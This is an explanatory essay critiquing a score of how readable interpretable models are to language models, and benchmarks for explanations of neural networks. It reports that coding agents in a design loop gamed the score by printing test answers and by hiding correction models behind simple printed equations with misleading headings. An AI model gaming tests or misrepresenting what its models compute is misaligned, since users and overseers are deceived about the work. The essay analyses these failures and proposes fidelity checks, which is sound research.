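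Singh and colleagues say they split the tests randomly, but the development set has 17 point simulation tests and two counterfactual tests, where a random split would have put about nine and six. The held-out set has nearly equal numbers of each kind of test, which suggests that the researchers wrote it separately. The two kinds of simulation make up 63% of the development tests but 34% of the held-out ones, so a model that is easy to simulate but hard to reason about backwards will do better on the development set than on the held-out set.

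Pass rates across the existing models and hundreds of new ones from the same project show that some questions are hard for reasons other than the model's form. On the held-out tests, the language model correctly predicted an output from seven to nine active features 90% of the time, but was right only 29% of the time for linear data with two to four features. It correctly gave the effect of a change smaller than one unit 95% of the time, but the effect of a change of several units only 19% of the time.

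A fixed tolerance may explain the second gap. If the printed slope is wrong by 0.2, the error is 0.1 for a step of half a unit and 1 for a step of five units, so the same tolerance could accept the first answer and reject the second. The first gap is harder to explain. Each of these groups has only two or three tests, so one unusual question can change a group's pass rate a lot.

### Sixteen existing models

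Singh and colleagues scored 16 existing models before designing any of their own:

- three linear models: ordinary least squares, ridge regression and lasso
- four single trees, with 8 or 20 leaves
- two GAMs, one of them an explainable boosting machine (EBM)
- three models made of rules or sums of small trees
- a random forest, gradient-boosted trees, an ordinary neural network, and TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on the general task of predicting from tables.

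They compared each model's score with its accuracy on 65 tabular datasets. On each dataset, they ranked the 16 models together with 467 new ones by prediction error. They then averaged the ranks and divided by the number of models, so a lower number means better predictions.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reader, TabPFN had the best accuracy rank of any existing model, 0.16, but passed only 17% of the held-out tests. Ordinary least squares passed the most of any existing model, 69%, followed by an 8-leaf tree that pulls each leaf's prediction towards the averages of the nodes above it, with 66%. The accuracy ranks of these two were much worse, between 0.60 and 0.82. The EBM passed 49%.

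This is the trade-off many people expect between accuracy and interpretability, but the ranks don't show how large it is. A rank of 0.16 means about 77th place out of 483 on average. If many of the new models are similar, two models can be 200 places apart with only a small difference in error.

The scores also don't show that linear models are easier to read than small trees. The difference between 69% and 66% is about five of the 157 tests. Across three random seeds, the researchers reported only that the standard deviation was below three percentage points, so variation between runs might explain a gap this small. The gap between ordinary least squares and TabPFN, about 80 tests, is much too large to explain this way.

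### Other language models as readers

Because the scores could depend on which language model does the reading, Singh and colleagues rescored 41 of the existing and new models with two other language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Scores from GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.83 with those from GPT-5.4 and 0.85 with those from Haiku. The researchers also reworded the instructions for Haiku, so that check tests a change of reader and wording together.

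These are strong correlations, but they still allow large changes for individual models. The table shows four of the existing ones.

| Model | Score with GPT-4o | Score with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| EBM | 0.49 | about 0 |
| TabPFN | 0.17 | about 0 |

The figures don't all come from the same tests. Both scores for ordinary least squares come from the held-out tests, as do GPT-4o's scores for the EBM and TabPFN. According to the paper's text, the researchers used the development tests for the rescoring, but according to a figure caption, they used the held-out ones. This uncertainty matters little for a drop from 0.53 to 0.15, but it makes smaller differences hard to interpret.

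Scores were generally lower with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-4o. Besides the EBM, the existing models with the largest drops were the other GAM and two of the rule-based models, all of which have complicated displays. The simple 8-leaf trees scored higher with GPT-5.4. Most models scored higher with Haiku than with GPT-4o. So the high scores of small trees and ordinary least squares don't depend on using GPT-4o, but the positions of boosted trees and GAMs do.

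Singh and colleagues found that many of the drops occurred because GPT-5.4 often correctly declined to answer when a display didn't contain the answer, while GPT-4o sometimes answered anyway and was occasionally right by chance. This weakens their claim that a model can't score highly unless its display provides the necessary information. Boosted trees passed about half of the tests with GPT-4o as the reader, but failed most of those same tests with a more careful reader.

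Some tests are easy to guess. A reader who guesses which of two inputs gives the higher prediction will be right half the time. The synthetic formulas are also simple, so a reader who knows only which features matter might guess the rest from experience with textbook examples. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that language models simulating text classifiers can also do well without any explanation. Running every test with an empty display would show how much guessing contributes to each reader's scores.

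### The choice of display

The score applies to any model class because every model can be printed as text, but someone has to decide what to print. For the existing models, Singh and colleagues used tree diagrams, tables of weights, and lists of features in order of importance, among other formats. A reader can calculate predictions from a tree diagram or a table of weights, but not from a list of important features, whatever the model is. If a model is displayed only as such a list, a low score on point simulation reflects the list rather than the model.

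The majority vote shows how much this can matter. The tree can be printed as a few nested conditions, and the linear rule and the network as one-line formulas. A current language model could probably answer every question about all three, which would give them the same score. But the standard text for a neural network in the Python library scikit-learn lists only settings, such as the number of hidden units, and leaves out the weights. A reader given that text could only guess the outputs, so the same network could score near 1 or near 0 depending on how it is printed.

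There is evidence that the choice matters for real models too. Because an EBM is a GAM, a complete printout of its curves and any pair terms contains everything needed to calculate a prediction. A reader could at least use it to work out which feature matters most, so a score of about 0 suggests that the display was unusable.

*Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) got much better results by giving GPT-4 one curve at a time, written as a list of intervals and values. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. The older GPT-3.5 read only 3 of the 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 9 of the 31 curves.

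Large models had to be divided into curves. One EBM, which predicted deaths from pneumonia, took up 43,592 tokens (the pieces of words that language models process), more than GPT-4 could read at once. Its longest single curve took up only 2,345. Bordt and colleagues asked easier questions than Singh and colleagues, since reading one value from one curve doesn't require adding up the effects of several features. GPT-4 is also much older than GPT-5.4, so the difference in results can't be due to a more capable language model.

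A designer can also improve a model's score by changing only how the model is printed as text. This can be a real improvement, as when an almost straight curve is printed as a single slope. But the scoring method doesn't require the text to describe the whole model. Some of the new models in the same project print a simple equation while a hidden second model corrects their predictions.

The score also depends on how well the reader can calculate. For data with 12 active features, the language model predicted the output correctly 24% of the time, compared with 90% on a basic prediction test. Most people would struggle with that much mental arithmetic too. But a language model that can run code could copy all the weights of a large network into a program and answer every prediction question correctly. With such a reader, the simulation tests would mainly measure whether the display is complete,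 and a printout of 10,000 weights would score as well as a short equation.

### Answers taken from the data's formula

Singh and colleagues mark each answer against either the fitted model's output or the formula that generated the data. Their published list of tests doesn't show which one each test uses. The choice hardly matters for the ridge model, whose weights of 2.98 and 1.97 are close to the true values of 3 and 2, but it matters much more for models that fit the data less closely.

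Suppose we fit an 8-leaf tree to the same data and ask how much its prediction changes when x₀ rises from 0.2 to 1.2. If the tree has no threshold on x₀ between those values, the prediction doesn't change, and a reader who follows the tree will answer 0. If we grade answers against the true formula, which gives 3, we will mark that reader wrong and pass one who ignored the tree and guessed the formula.

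Tests of this kind favour model classes that resemble the formulas in the tests. Many of the formulas are linear, which helps linear models, while others have thresholds, which help trees. A highly flexible model can fit either kind, but its display may be too long to read. The overall score depends on how many formulas of each kind the researchers chose, and a different mix could change how the classes rank.

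When a test marks answers against the true formula, the readability score partly measures accuracy, which Singh and colleagues already measure separately. A low score could then mean that the display is hard to read or that the model is wrong. Marking every answer against the fitted model and reporting the fit to the true formula separately would remove this ambiguity. There is still a reasonable argument for using the true formula, because an agent that analyses data usually wants to learn about the world, and a clear description of a badly fitting model may mislead it.

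### Language models as stand-ins for people

Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures interpretability for humans, and leave that question to future user studies. An earlier score has the same limitation. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023), one language model describes a program in plain English and another rebuilds the program from the description. The score measures how similarly the original and the rebuilt program behave. A third language model checks that the description doesn't contain programming jargon, because otherwise the first could dictate the code.

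Bashir and colleagues tested their score on programs they knew were hard to read. Some were winning entries from a contest for obscure code, and others were programs for playing a strategy game, to which the researchers had added useless lines. The score fell as the programs became more obscure. The same check would work for the agent interpretability score, since a researcher could print one fitted model in several increasingly confusing ways.

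But passing this check wouldn't make the score valid for people. Bashir and colleagues warn that a program a language model can explain may still baffle a beginner who wants to learn from it, because the language model may have much more knowledge of strategy games. They also advise against optimizing for their score, whereas Singh and colleagues optimize for theirs.

Text that language models read easily can be very hard for people. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, had language models compress passages into a mix of abbreviations, symbols, emojis and fragments of several languages. University students answered fewer questions correctly from the compressed text than from the original, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate. The comparison used only ten passages with three questions each, and none of the passages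 described a machine learning model. But it shows that searching for displays that language models can read could produce ones that people can't.

The best evidence for using language models in place of human participants comes from a repeat of a human experiment. In the original, participants used two kinds of explanation to judge whether a driver was over the alcohol limit or whether a chemical was safe. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, gave the same tasks to seven language models. The best two reproduced six of the nine statistical findings. Agreement was highest when the task was to predict the AI system's output and lowest when it was to rate confidence. The prediction task is also the most similar to Singh and colleagues' tests.

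This support is modest because it comes from one experiment, which the language models may have seen in training, and the two kinds of explanation were similar to each other. Size also didn't reliably predict which language models would match people, since the smaller of two Llama models agreed with the human results more often than the larger. The experiment didn't compare model classes either, and a language model could respond to two styles of explanation much as people do but still find a table of weights far easier than they would.

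In Slack and colleagues' experiment, people simulated trees more accurately than logistic models, while GPT-4o did about equally well with a small tree and ordinary least squares. The difference may come from the readers, but the models, displays and questions also differed. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same printed models and questions they gave the language models.

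## How automatically designed models raised their readability score

Singh and colleagues built their score so that software could optimize it. They had coding agents repeatedly redesign a model class to make it more accurate and easier for a language model to read. Some of the new models raised their scores by printing answers to the test questions. Others printed a simple formula but used a different function to make predictions. One of these, HingeEBM, seemed to escape the usual trade-off between accuracy and readability, because it predicted almost as well as TabPFN and passed slightly more of the held-out tests than ordinary least squares.

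### The design loop

Each design is a Python class that works with scikit-learn. One part of the code fits the model to data, another makes predictions, and a third prints the fitted model as text. The loop has four steps:

1. The agent writes a new class or changes an existing one.
2. A program measures the model's prediction error on 65 tabular datasets, each cut down to at most 1,000 rows and 50 features.
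3. GPT-4o answers the 43 development tests using only the printed text.
4. The agent uses both results to decide what to try next.

Singh and colleagues ran this loop nine times, six with Anthropic's Claude Code and three with OpenAI's Codex. The agents tried 627 designs, 467 of which are in the final comparison. GPT-4o answered about 33,600 test questions during the runs.

The loop measures accuracy using a model's prediction code and readability using its printing code. Only the tests connect the two, and they use synthetic data from simple formulas. On the 65 datasets that determine the accuracy rank, nothing checks whether the printed text describes the predictions. An agent can therefore improve the two pieces of code separately. Singh and colleagues found that eight of the ten new models they examined closely had a display optimized independently of the predictor.

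Some of what the agents found is ordinary good design. Many of the models have a fixed size limit, such as a maximum depth, a maximum number of features, or a fixed number of points where a curve may bend. Their printouts therefore stay short no matter how much data the models are fitted to, unlike an EBM's.

### Printing the answers to the tests

Some models scored well on the development tests but much worse on the held-out ones, most noticeably in the Codex run with the highest reasoning effort. Singh and colleagues inspected these models and found that many had answers to the development tests in their printed text.

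Suppose a designer prints only the majority network's settings and the line "output for 1, 1, 0: 1". A language model can then pass a test on 1, 1, 0, although it has learned nothing about the other seven inputs. A held-out test on 0, 1, 0 exposes the trick because the printout doesn't include that output.

Singh and colleagues suggest letting agents run the tests only through an interface that hides the questions and expected answers. This would make reciting much harder, but it wouldn't remove the effect of luck. If a model has a 70% chance of passing each of 43 independent tests, its score varies by about seven percentage points from one set of tests to another. The top scorer among several hundred models should therefore score lower on new tests, even if its printout is honest, because choosing the highest score favors lucky models (the regressional form of Goodhart's law).

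The researchers compared development and held-out scores in four of the runs to find out whether the other models' scores carried over to new tests. They first excluded the models whose held-out scores were far below their development scores. Across the remaining 228 points, the correlation between the two scores was 0.65.

The researchers chose which models to exclude by looking at the gap between the two scores, and removing the models with the largest gaps automatically raises the correlation. If the two scores were unrelated and each spread evenly between 0 and 1, dropping every model whose held-out score was more than 0.2 below its development score would leave a correlation of 0.43 among the rest. The figure of 0.65 therefore overstates how well a development score predicts the held-out score of a new model. It is still reasonable to ask how well the score works for models that don't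 recite answers, but a fairer analysis would identify the models that do by reading their code before anyone sees the held-out scores. It would also report the correlation for all the models.

### What HingeEBM prints and what it computes

Held-out tests don't detect when a model's display is suited to all tests of that kind. HingeEBM passed 71% of the held-out tests, even though it makes its predictions with a different function from the equation it prints.

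The model has two stages. The first uses hinge terms, which are flat on one side of a point called a knot and sloped on the other. A rising hinge is max(0, x − t), where t is the knot, and a falling hinge is max(0, t − x). The program creates both kinds at two knots for each feature, and lasso selects a small set of them along with ordinary linear terms. The second stage fits an EBM to the residuals, the differences between the data and the first stage's predictions. The model's prediction is the sum of the two stages, but the printout leaves out the EBM.

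The printout also simplifies the first stage by ignoring the flat side of each hinge, so 2 × max(0, x − 1) becomes the straight line 2x − 2. This is correct when x is above 1, but at x = 0 the hinge equals 0 and the line gives −2. Singh and colleagues say the printed equation is exact for the first stage above the highest active knot. That can be true only if there are no falling hinges, because a falling hinge is flat above its knot and the printout gives it a slope there. If a feature has a rising and a falling hinge at 0, both with weight 1, they add up to |x|. The printed slopes are 1 and −1, which cancel, so the feature seems to have no effect.

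Singh and colleagues show the printout for synthetic data with the formula

y = 2x₀ + 0.5x₁ + f(x₂) + noise,

where f(x₂) is 1.5x₂ when x₂ is positive and 0.3x₂ otherwise. HingeEBM prints

y = 1.9688x₀ + 0.5194x₁ + 1.5351x₂ − 0.1190.

When x₀ and x₁ are 0 and x₂ is 2, the equation gives 2.95, close to the correct 3. When x₂ is −2, it gives −3.19, while the true formula gives −0.6. The model's own prediction at that point isn't published, but it is presumably much closer to −0.6, since the extra terms are meant to fit such bends. A reader of the equation would also expect that raising x₂ from −2 to −1 adds 1.54 to the output, about five times the true effect.

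The paper calls the slope of 1.54 an approximate average effect, but if x₂ follows a standard normal distribution, half of its values are negative and the average slope is (1.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.9. The printed slope is close to 1.5, the slope of the steeper half, as expected from a rule that ignores the flat side of each hinge.

The heading above the equation is "Ridge Regression", followed by a penalty setting. HingeEBM doesn't use ridge regression, and an actual ridge regression would have described the data better. If x₂ follows a standard bell curve, the best straight line for its effect is about 0.9x₂ + 0.48, which gives −1.3 at x₂ = −2, an error of 0.7 instead of 2.6. The false heading probably helps the score by indicating that the language model can calculate predictions directly from the equation.

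Another new model, SmartAdditive, prints the same heading although it is a GAM built from small trees. Its display is much more faithful. It prints a feature as a single slope only if a straight line explains more than 90% of the variance of that feature's curve, and otherwise prints the curve as a table of intervals. For the data above, it shows x₂ as a table, and the printout gives −0.38 at x₂ = −2. The model also smooths its curves before printing them, which makes more of them nearly straight and simplifies both the predictions and the text.

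A later version lowers the threshold from 90% to 70%. By the same bell-curve calculation, a straight line explains 86% of the variance in the effect of x₂, so the original version prints the bend, while the later one would replace it with a single slope.

### Hidden corrections

Agents arrived at hidden corrections in several separate runs. A model called RidgeRFResid prints a real ridge regression, but its predictions are

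ridge prediction + 0.6 × random forest prediction,

where the forest has 100 trees of depth 5, fitted to the ridge model's residuals. Such a forest can have 3,200 leaves. The printed equation correctly describes the ridge part, and GPT-4o passed 67% of the tests with it, but a reader has no way of knowing that the forest exists.

Combining a readable model with an opaque one is acceptable if the designer discloses it. In *A Semiparametric Approach to Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), Sani, Nabi and colleagues add a residual piece to a readable model and openly call that piece uninterpretable. *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021) uses a similar design, in which single features capture the main trend and a black-box model accounts for interactions. In one example, the black-box model adds $10,000 to a prediction. A user who sees that amount knows how much of the prediction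 the readable part does not explain.

HingeEBM could print a similar warning, but the loop gives agents a reason to leave it out. A careful reader who knew about an unseen correction might decline to calculate an exact prediction and so fail the test. In one development test, the reader must say whether ten operations are enough to compute the model. The reader would answer yes because HingeEBM's equation needs only three multiplications and three additions, although the complete model may also need an EBM trained for 1,000 rounds.

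The hidden EBM may also be missing when the tests are run. HingeEBM fits it only if the residuals exceed a 10% threshold. The paper's wording is unclear, but if the threshold is the share of variance that the first stage leaves unexplained, many of the simple synthetic datasets would fall below it. The tests would then be run on a model without the hidden EBM, even though the accuracy comparison on real data would include it.

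The printed example only partly supports this reading. If all the features follow standard normal distributions, even a linear fit would leave about 4% of the variance in the example unexplained. By this reading, the EBM would not have been fitted, and the whole error at x₂ = −2 would come from the simplified hinges. But Singh and colleagues say the hidden EBM captured the bend.

### How much of the accuracy readers can't see

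The table lists the ten models that Singh and colleagues examined, along with any information in their descriptions about parts missing from the printout. A lower accuracy rank is better.

| Model | Used for predictions but not printed | Accuracy rank | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HingeEBM | EBM fitted to the residuals | 0.19 | 71% |
| DistilledTreeBlendAtlas | Unclear, possibly boosted trees and a forest | 0.25 | 71% |
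| DualPathSparseSymbolic | Blend of boosted trees, a forest and ridge | 0.29 | 71% |
| HybridGAM | Random forest fitted to the residuals | 0.29 | 68% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | Boosted trees | 0.36 | 80% |
| SparseSignedBasisPursuit | None described | 0.48 | 76% |
| HingeGAM | Small bends in some curves | 0.49 | 78% |
| WinsorizedSparseOLS | None described | 0.58 | 73% |
| TinyDTDepth2 | None described | 0.59 | 71% |
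| SmartAdditive | Small bends in some curves | 0.62 | 73% |

The five most accurate models are the ones with hidden predictors, though only four of them have one if DistilledTreeBlendAtlas predicts with the model it prints. Their average rank is 0.28, compared with 0.55 for the other five. Yet they passed 72% of the tests, and the other five passed 74%. The score hardly reflects that half of the printouts may leave out most of the model.

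The most direct comparison is between HybridGAM and SmartAdditive, because HybridGAM is essentially SmartAdditive's display with a hidden forest. With the forest, the model's rank improves from 0.62 to 0.29, about 160 places out of 483, but it passes about eight fewer of the 157 tests. HingeEBM and HingeGAM have a similar gap in rank, but they also use different numbers of knots, so the hidden EBM may not account for all of it. To measure how much the hidden parts contribute, the researchers would have to remove them from each model and recompute the errors.

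Models with no large hidden parts still made some progress. SparseSignedBasisPursuit ranked 0.48 and passed 76% of the tests, while ordinary least squares ranked worse and passed 69%. This gain is real but moderate, and much smaller than the one HingeEBM appears to offer.

HingeEBM's advantage is smaller with a better reader. When GPT-5.4 was the reader, one version of HingeEBM passed only 50% of the tests. Singh and colleagues also ran the whole loop once with GPT-5.4 as the reader. The best designs from that run passed 71% to 73% of the held-out tests, compared with 69% for ordinary least squares. Most were regularized linear models, small trees, or programs that choose a model for each dataset. A better reader may therefore steer agents away from some misleading displays, but this run doesn't prove it. Some of its designs were also simplified copies of more complex models, and a reader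 that sees only text can't detect a correction the text doesn't mention.

### One row or many

Two models might also use their printed equation to predict a single row and a complex model to predict many rows submitted together. According to their descriptions, DualPathSparseSymbolic uses a blend of complex models for "batch prediction" and a "single-row" equation for display, while TeacherStudentRuleSpline has boosted trees for its "batch path". These descriptions may mean only that the complex model makes the predictions and the equation is printed.

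If so, the same loan applicant could get different predictions depending on whether the bank submitted the application alone or with others. The model could also do well in both parts of the loop even if its display didn't match the predictions behind its accuracy rank. A test question about one input would compare the printed equation with its own predictions, while the accuracy measurement, which uses whole datasets, would score the complex model.

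A user can find out by getting predictions for 100 rows together, then one row at a time, and comparing the results. They should be identical apart from rounding. Reading the prediction code would also show whether it checks the number of rows.

### Better results on a data-analysis benchmark

Singh and colleagues acknowledge the recited answers and say their score is an imperfect proxy. They defend it with the held-out results and with an experiment in which agents used the new models to analyse data. The experiment used *BLADE* (2024), a benchmark of research questions from the scientific literature. Data scientists and researchers analysed each dataset independently, and their analyses are the standard for judging an agent's answer. *BLADE* originally had 12 datasets, and Singh and colleagues report results for 13.

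Four agents answered the questions with standard tools and again with a prompt that emphasized the new models. A language model graded each answer for correctness, completeness and clarity. Each agent ran three times for every dataset and condition, and the language model graded each run three times.

| Agent | Average score, standard tools | Average score, new models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 73% |
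| GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 8% |

The paper's text reports an improvement on all 13 datasets for every agent, but its detailed results include one exception. Copilot with Sonnet fell from 7.9 to 7.7 on a dataset about California schools, a drop too small to affect the overall result. More importantly, the gain shrinks as the agent gets better, so more capable agents may benefit little.

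The researchers also tried prompts that emphasized one of two existing packages of interpretable models. These prompts changed the two Copilot agents' scores by less than 4% in either direction, so simply encouraging an agent to use readable models doesn't explain the large gains.

The experiment does show that the loop produced more than tricks for passing its own tests, because recited answers to questions about synthetic formulas would be useless on *BLADE*. The grading is also more reliable than a language model's unaided judgment, because the grader can compare each answer with the experts' analyses.

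But the experiment doesn't test whether the printed formulas describe the models. *BLADE*'s questions are about relationships in the data, such as whether gender affects mortgage decisions. On the mortgage data, HingeEBM's printed coefficients showed a small effect of gender, and the Copilot agent with Gemini improved from 4.6 to 8.6. The agent needed only the direction and rough size of the effect, and didn't have to predict HingeEBM's output for any particular applicant. The hidden EBM could have been very different from the printed equation without affecting the grade.

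An ordinary linear regression also prints a direction and size for each feature. The gains may therefore come from showing the agent a short list of coefficients, and the hidden parts may contribute nothing. Giving agents an ordinary regression with the same layout would test this. A second comparison could use HingeEBM with the correction mentioned in its printout.

A misleading display might even improve the grades. Grading for completeness and clarity favours a definite statement about each feature, even if that statement overstates the slope. In the synthetic example, an agent that reported an effect of 1.54 for x₂ would overstate the average effect by about 70%, but a grader checking only whether the effect was positive would mark the answer correct.

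### Checking the displayed formula against the predictions

A direct check would ask whether someone who follows the printed text gets the model's predictions. It has four steps:

1. Turn the printed text into a program, using nothing else about the model.
2. Collect fresh inputs that the designer hasn't seen, including rows from real datasets and unusual values of each feature.
3. Compute both the program's output and the model's prediction for each input, submitting the rows together and one at a time.
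4. Report how closely they agree.

If d(x) is the result from the display and f(x) is the model's prediction, one measure of agreement is

fidelity = 1 − Σ(f(x) − d(x))² / Σ(f(x) − average prediction)².

A display scores 1 if it always gives the model's prediction. An 8-leaf tree printed in full would score 1 apart from rounding, and so would an EBM if its printout included every curve and pair term. If a printout doesn't determine an answer for some input, the check should count that input as a failure. This would also catch a printout that lists a few answers and leaves out the rest of the model.

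The average alone can hide serious errors. Suppose HingeEBM matched the true formula exactly in the synthetic example, with all features following independent standard normal distributions. Its printed equation would have a fidelity of 0.83, but the typical error would be about 0.1 when x₂ is positive and 1.3 when it is negative. The check should therefore also report the largest gap and the errors for different ranges of each feature.

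As with interaction strength, the result depends on which output is compared. A ridge regression with almost no penalty, fitted to the majority vote, would print s/2 − 1/4. If a hidden forest corrected every prediction to 0 or 1, the printed formula would have a fidelity of 0.75. But answering yes whenever the formula gives at least 1/2 would reproduce every majority decision, so the formula would be exact for someone who needs only the decision, though not for someone who uses the number.

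This check doesn't need a language model to answer questions about the text, so it avoids the problem Poché and colleagues found with readers who predict well without using the explanation. Someone still has to turn the text into a program. A language model could do that, but it might fill gaps in the text without reporting them. It would be safer to require designers to supply the displayed formula as a program and to generate the printed text from it automatically.

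The same program allows a fairer accuracy comparison, because Singh and colleagues could use it to compute each model's prediction error from the displayed formula instead of the hidden predictor. HingeEBM's accuracy rank would then reflect the equation that GPT-4o read, and adding an undisclosed forest to a ridge regression would not improve its rank. Designers could still combine a readable formula with an opaque correction, but they would have to report the error of the formula alone as well as that of the full model.

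High fidelity doesn't make a display readable, so the reading tests are still needed. A designer could also move the difficult part into a new term, such as "+ correction(x)", as with the precomputed majority vote m. The check would therefore have to require that the text shown to the reader define every name it uses.

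## Explanation scores for neural networks that can be passed without explaining

A decision tree or a GAM can be printed in a form that lets a reader reproduce every prediction, but a language model with billions of weights can't. Researchers usually explain one prediction or one internal unit of such a network at a time and then score the explanation. A high score is often treated as evidence that the network itself is interpretable. For example, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) calls its network "highly interpretable", partly because explanations of its neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.565 for a small conventional network. To compute the score, the language model GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 neurons from passages that activated it strongly, then used the description to guess which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Random guessing would score 0.5.

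Automated scores are popular because people can't check millions of units by hand. EleutherAI, an AI research group, estimates that describing 1.5 million units extracted from the language model GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier automated methods. But several automated scores can be high even when the explanation contributes nothing.

### Deleting the highlighted words

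Many explanations of text classifiers highlight the words that supposedly mattered most. The ERASER benchmark scores such highlights by running the classifier on parts of the text. Let f be the classifier's confidence in the label it gave the full text. Then

comprehensiveness = f(full text) − f(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = f(highlighted words alone) − f(full text).

These are the definitions used in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023), which reverses the sign of ERASER's sufficiency so that higher is better for both measures. In the paper's example, a classifier is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is a positive review. If its confidence falls to 40% without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If its confidence is 65% with only the highlighted words, sufficiency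 is 0.65 − 0.7 = −0.05. With an original confidence of 0.7, comprehensiveness can be at most 0.7 and sufficiency at most 0.3, so their sum can't exceed 1.

Both scores are weak because they depend on fragments of text that no reviewer would write. A classifier's behaviour on real reviews doesn't determine what it does with these fragments, so a designer can change how it handles the fragments without changing how it handles real reviews.

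Suppose the majority network counts a missing vote as 0.5, and the votes are 1, 1 and 0. Highlighting the two yes votes, which decide the result, gives a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0, the best possible scores. Highlighting only the losing vote gives 0 and −1, the worst possible. The designer then adds two rules for missing votes. If one vote is missing and the other two agree, the network outputs the opposite of those two. If two votes are missing, it outputs the opposite of the remaining one. The outputs for all eight complete inputs stay the same, but highlighting the losing vote now gets the best possible scores, and highlighting the two yes votes gets the worst.

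Hsia and colleagues did something similar with real classifiers. They trained a second network, the detector, to recognize whether its input was a complete text, the highlighted words alone, or a text without its highlighted words. For the two kinds of fragment, it also had to identify the label the classifier had given the full text. The combined model passes complete texts to the original classifier, so their predictions and highlights stay the same. It outputs 100% confidence in the label when it detects highlighted words alone and 0% when it detects a text without them.

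The table shows the results for movie reviews. Three standard methods each highlighted 10% of the words, and a fourth highlighted words at random.

| Highlighting method | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, with detector | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
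| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

Comprehensiveness rose by an average of 0.59. Sufficiency hardly changed for the three standard methods, because the original classifier was already 85.8% confident when given only the highlighted words. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages, comprehensiveness rose by 0.63 and sufficiency by 0.20. With LIME, the sum of the two scores reached the maximum of 1.00. The classifier's accuracy score stayed the same on both datasets. On two others it fell by up to 1.5 points, presumably because the detector misclassified some complete texts as fragments.

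With the detector, random words scored higher on comprehensiveness than any standard method did without it. The paper gives identical figures for random words on the movie reviews and on BoolQ, so at least one set is probably a copying error. But the pattern also appears on MultiRC, another reading dataset, where random words scored 0.75 with the detector and no standard method scored above 0.31 without it.

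So a classifier can get high scores because of how it handles damaged text, even if the highlights reveal nothing about how it handles intact text. The experiment shows that deliberate cheating is easy, but not that ordinary classifiers get high scores this way. An auditor would find the detector by reading the code. Without the code, an auditor might still expose it by testing the classifier on fragments made in a way the designer didn't expect, since Hsia and colleagues had to train a new detector for each classifier and highlighting method.

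### Highlights that encode the label

Some classifiers have one part that selects a few words and another that predicts the label from those words alone. The selector can determine the label itself and encode it in its choice of words, so these classifiers can be less transparent than they seem. For example, the selector could pick a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one.

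An earlier research group designed a metric called EVAL-X to catch this. It uses a separate evaluator network, which learns to predict the true label from texts with random words removed. The evaluator has never learned the selector's code, so it should predict the label poorly from a lone comma. Hsia and colleagues counted a code as detected if the evaluator's accuracy on the selected words was more than 10% below the classifier's.

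They passed the metric with a code that the evaluator already understands. For each word, they counted how often it appeared in positive and in negative training reviews. Given a new review and the classifier's label, their method selects the words in the review that are most typical of that label. It uses no other information about the classifier. With one selected word, the evaluator was right 61.5% of the time, so the metric detected the code. With ten words it was right 83.7% of the time, just enough to pass, and with 100 words it nearly matched the classifier's 92.5%.

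Someone with access to the evaluator can do even better by searching each review for a single word that makes the evaluator give the desired label. To work without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of the evaluator and used their combined votes to choose the words. Measured by accuracy, this method passed the test at 50 words or more.

Words like "wonderful" may well have influenced the classifier, so these highlights aren't always wrong. But the method would highlight the same words for any two classifiers that gave the review the same label, even if one relied entirely on the director's name. EVAL-X therefore rewarded highlighting words that were evidence for the label, whether or not the classifier had used them.

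### Using the score to find the explanation

In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) draw a more optimistic conclusion from how easy these scores are to optimize. They argue that if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, we should search for the explanation with the best scores instead of inventing other methods and hoping that they score well. They call a metric solvable if such a search is possible.

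Their versions of the two scores remove or add words one at a time, from most to least important, and average the change in confidence over all steps. An explanation is then a ranking of the words. A sentence of 19 words, the average length in their movie-review data, has more than 10¹⁷ possible rankings, so they used beam search, which builds rankings one word at a time and keeps only the best 100 partial rankings at each step.

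Zhou and Shah keep ERASER's original sign for sufficiency, so lower is better. The search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME, the best existing method. Even a search that kept only one partial ranking beat LIME, and it was more than ten times faster.

Because of Goodhart's law, the search might find rankings that do well only on the two scores it optimizes. Zhou and Shah therefore tested its rankings on four other scores. The table compares the search with LIME, random rankings, and occlusion, which rates each word by how much the model's confidence changes when only that word is missing.

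| Score | Better | Search | LIME | Occlusion | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often removing the top word changes the label | Higher | 25.0% | 25.5% | 26.4% | 3.4% |
| Share of words to remove before the label changes | Lower | 25.2% | 28.1% | 40.6% | 72.3% |
| Match between a word's rating and the effect of removing it | Higher | 0.44 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Whether confidence rises steadily as words are added | Higher | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

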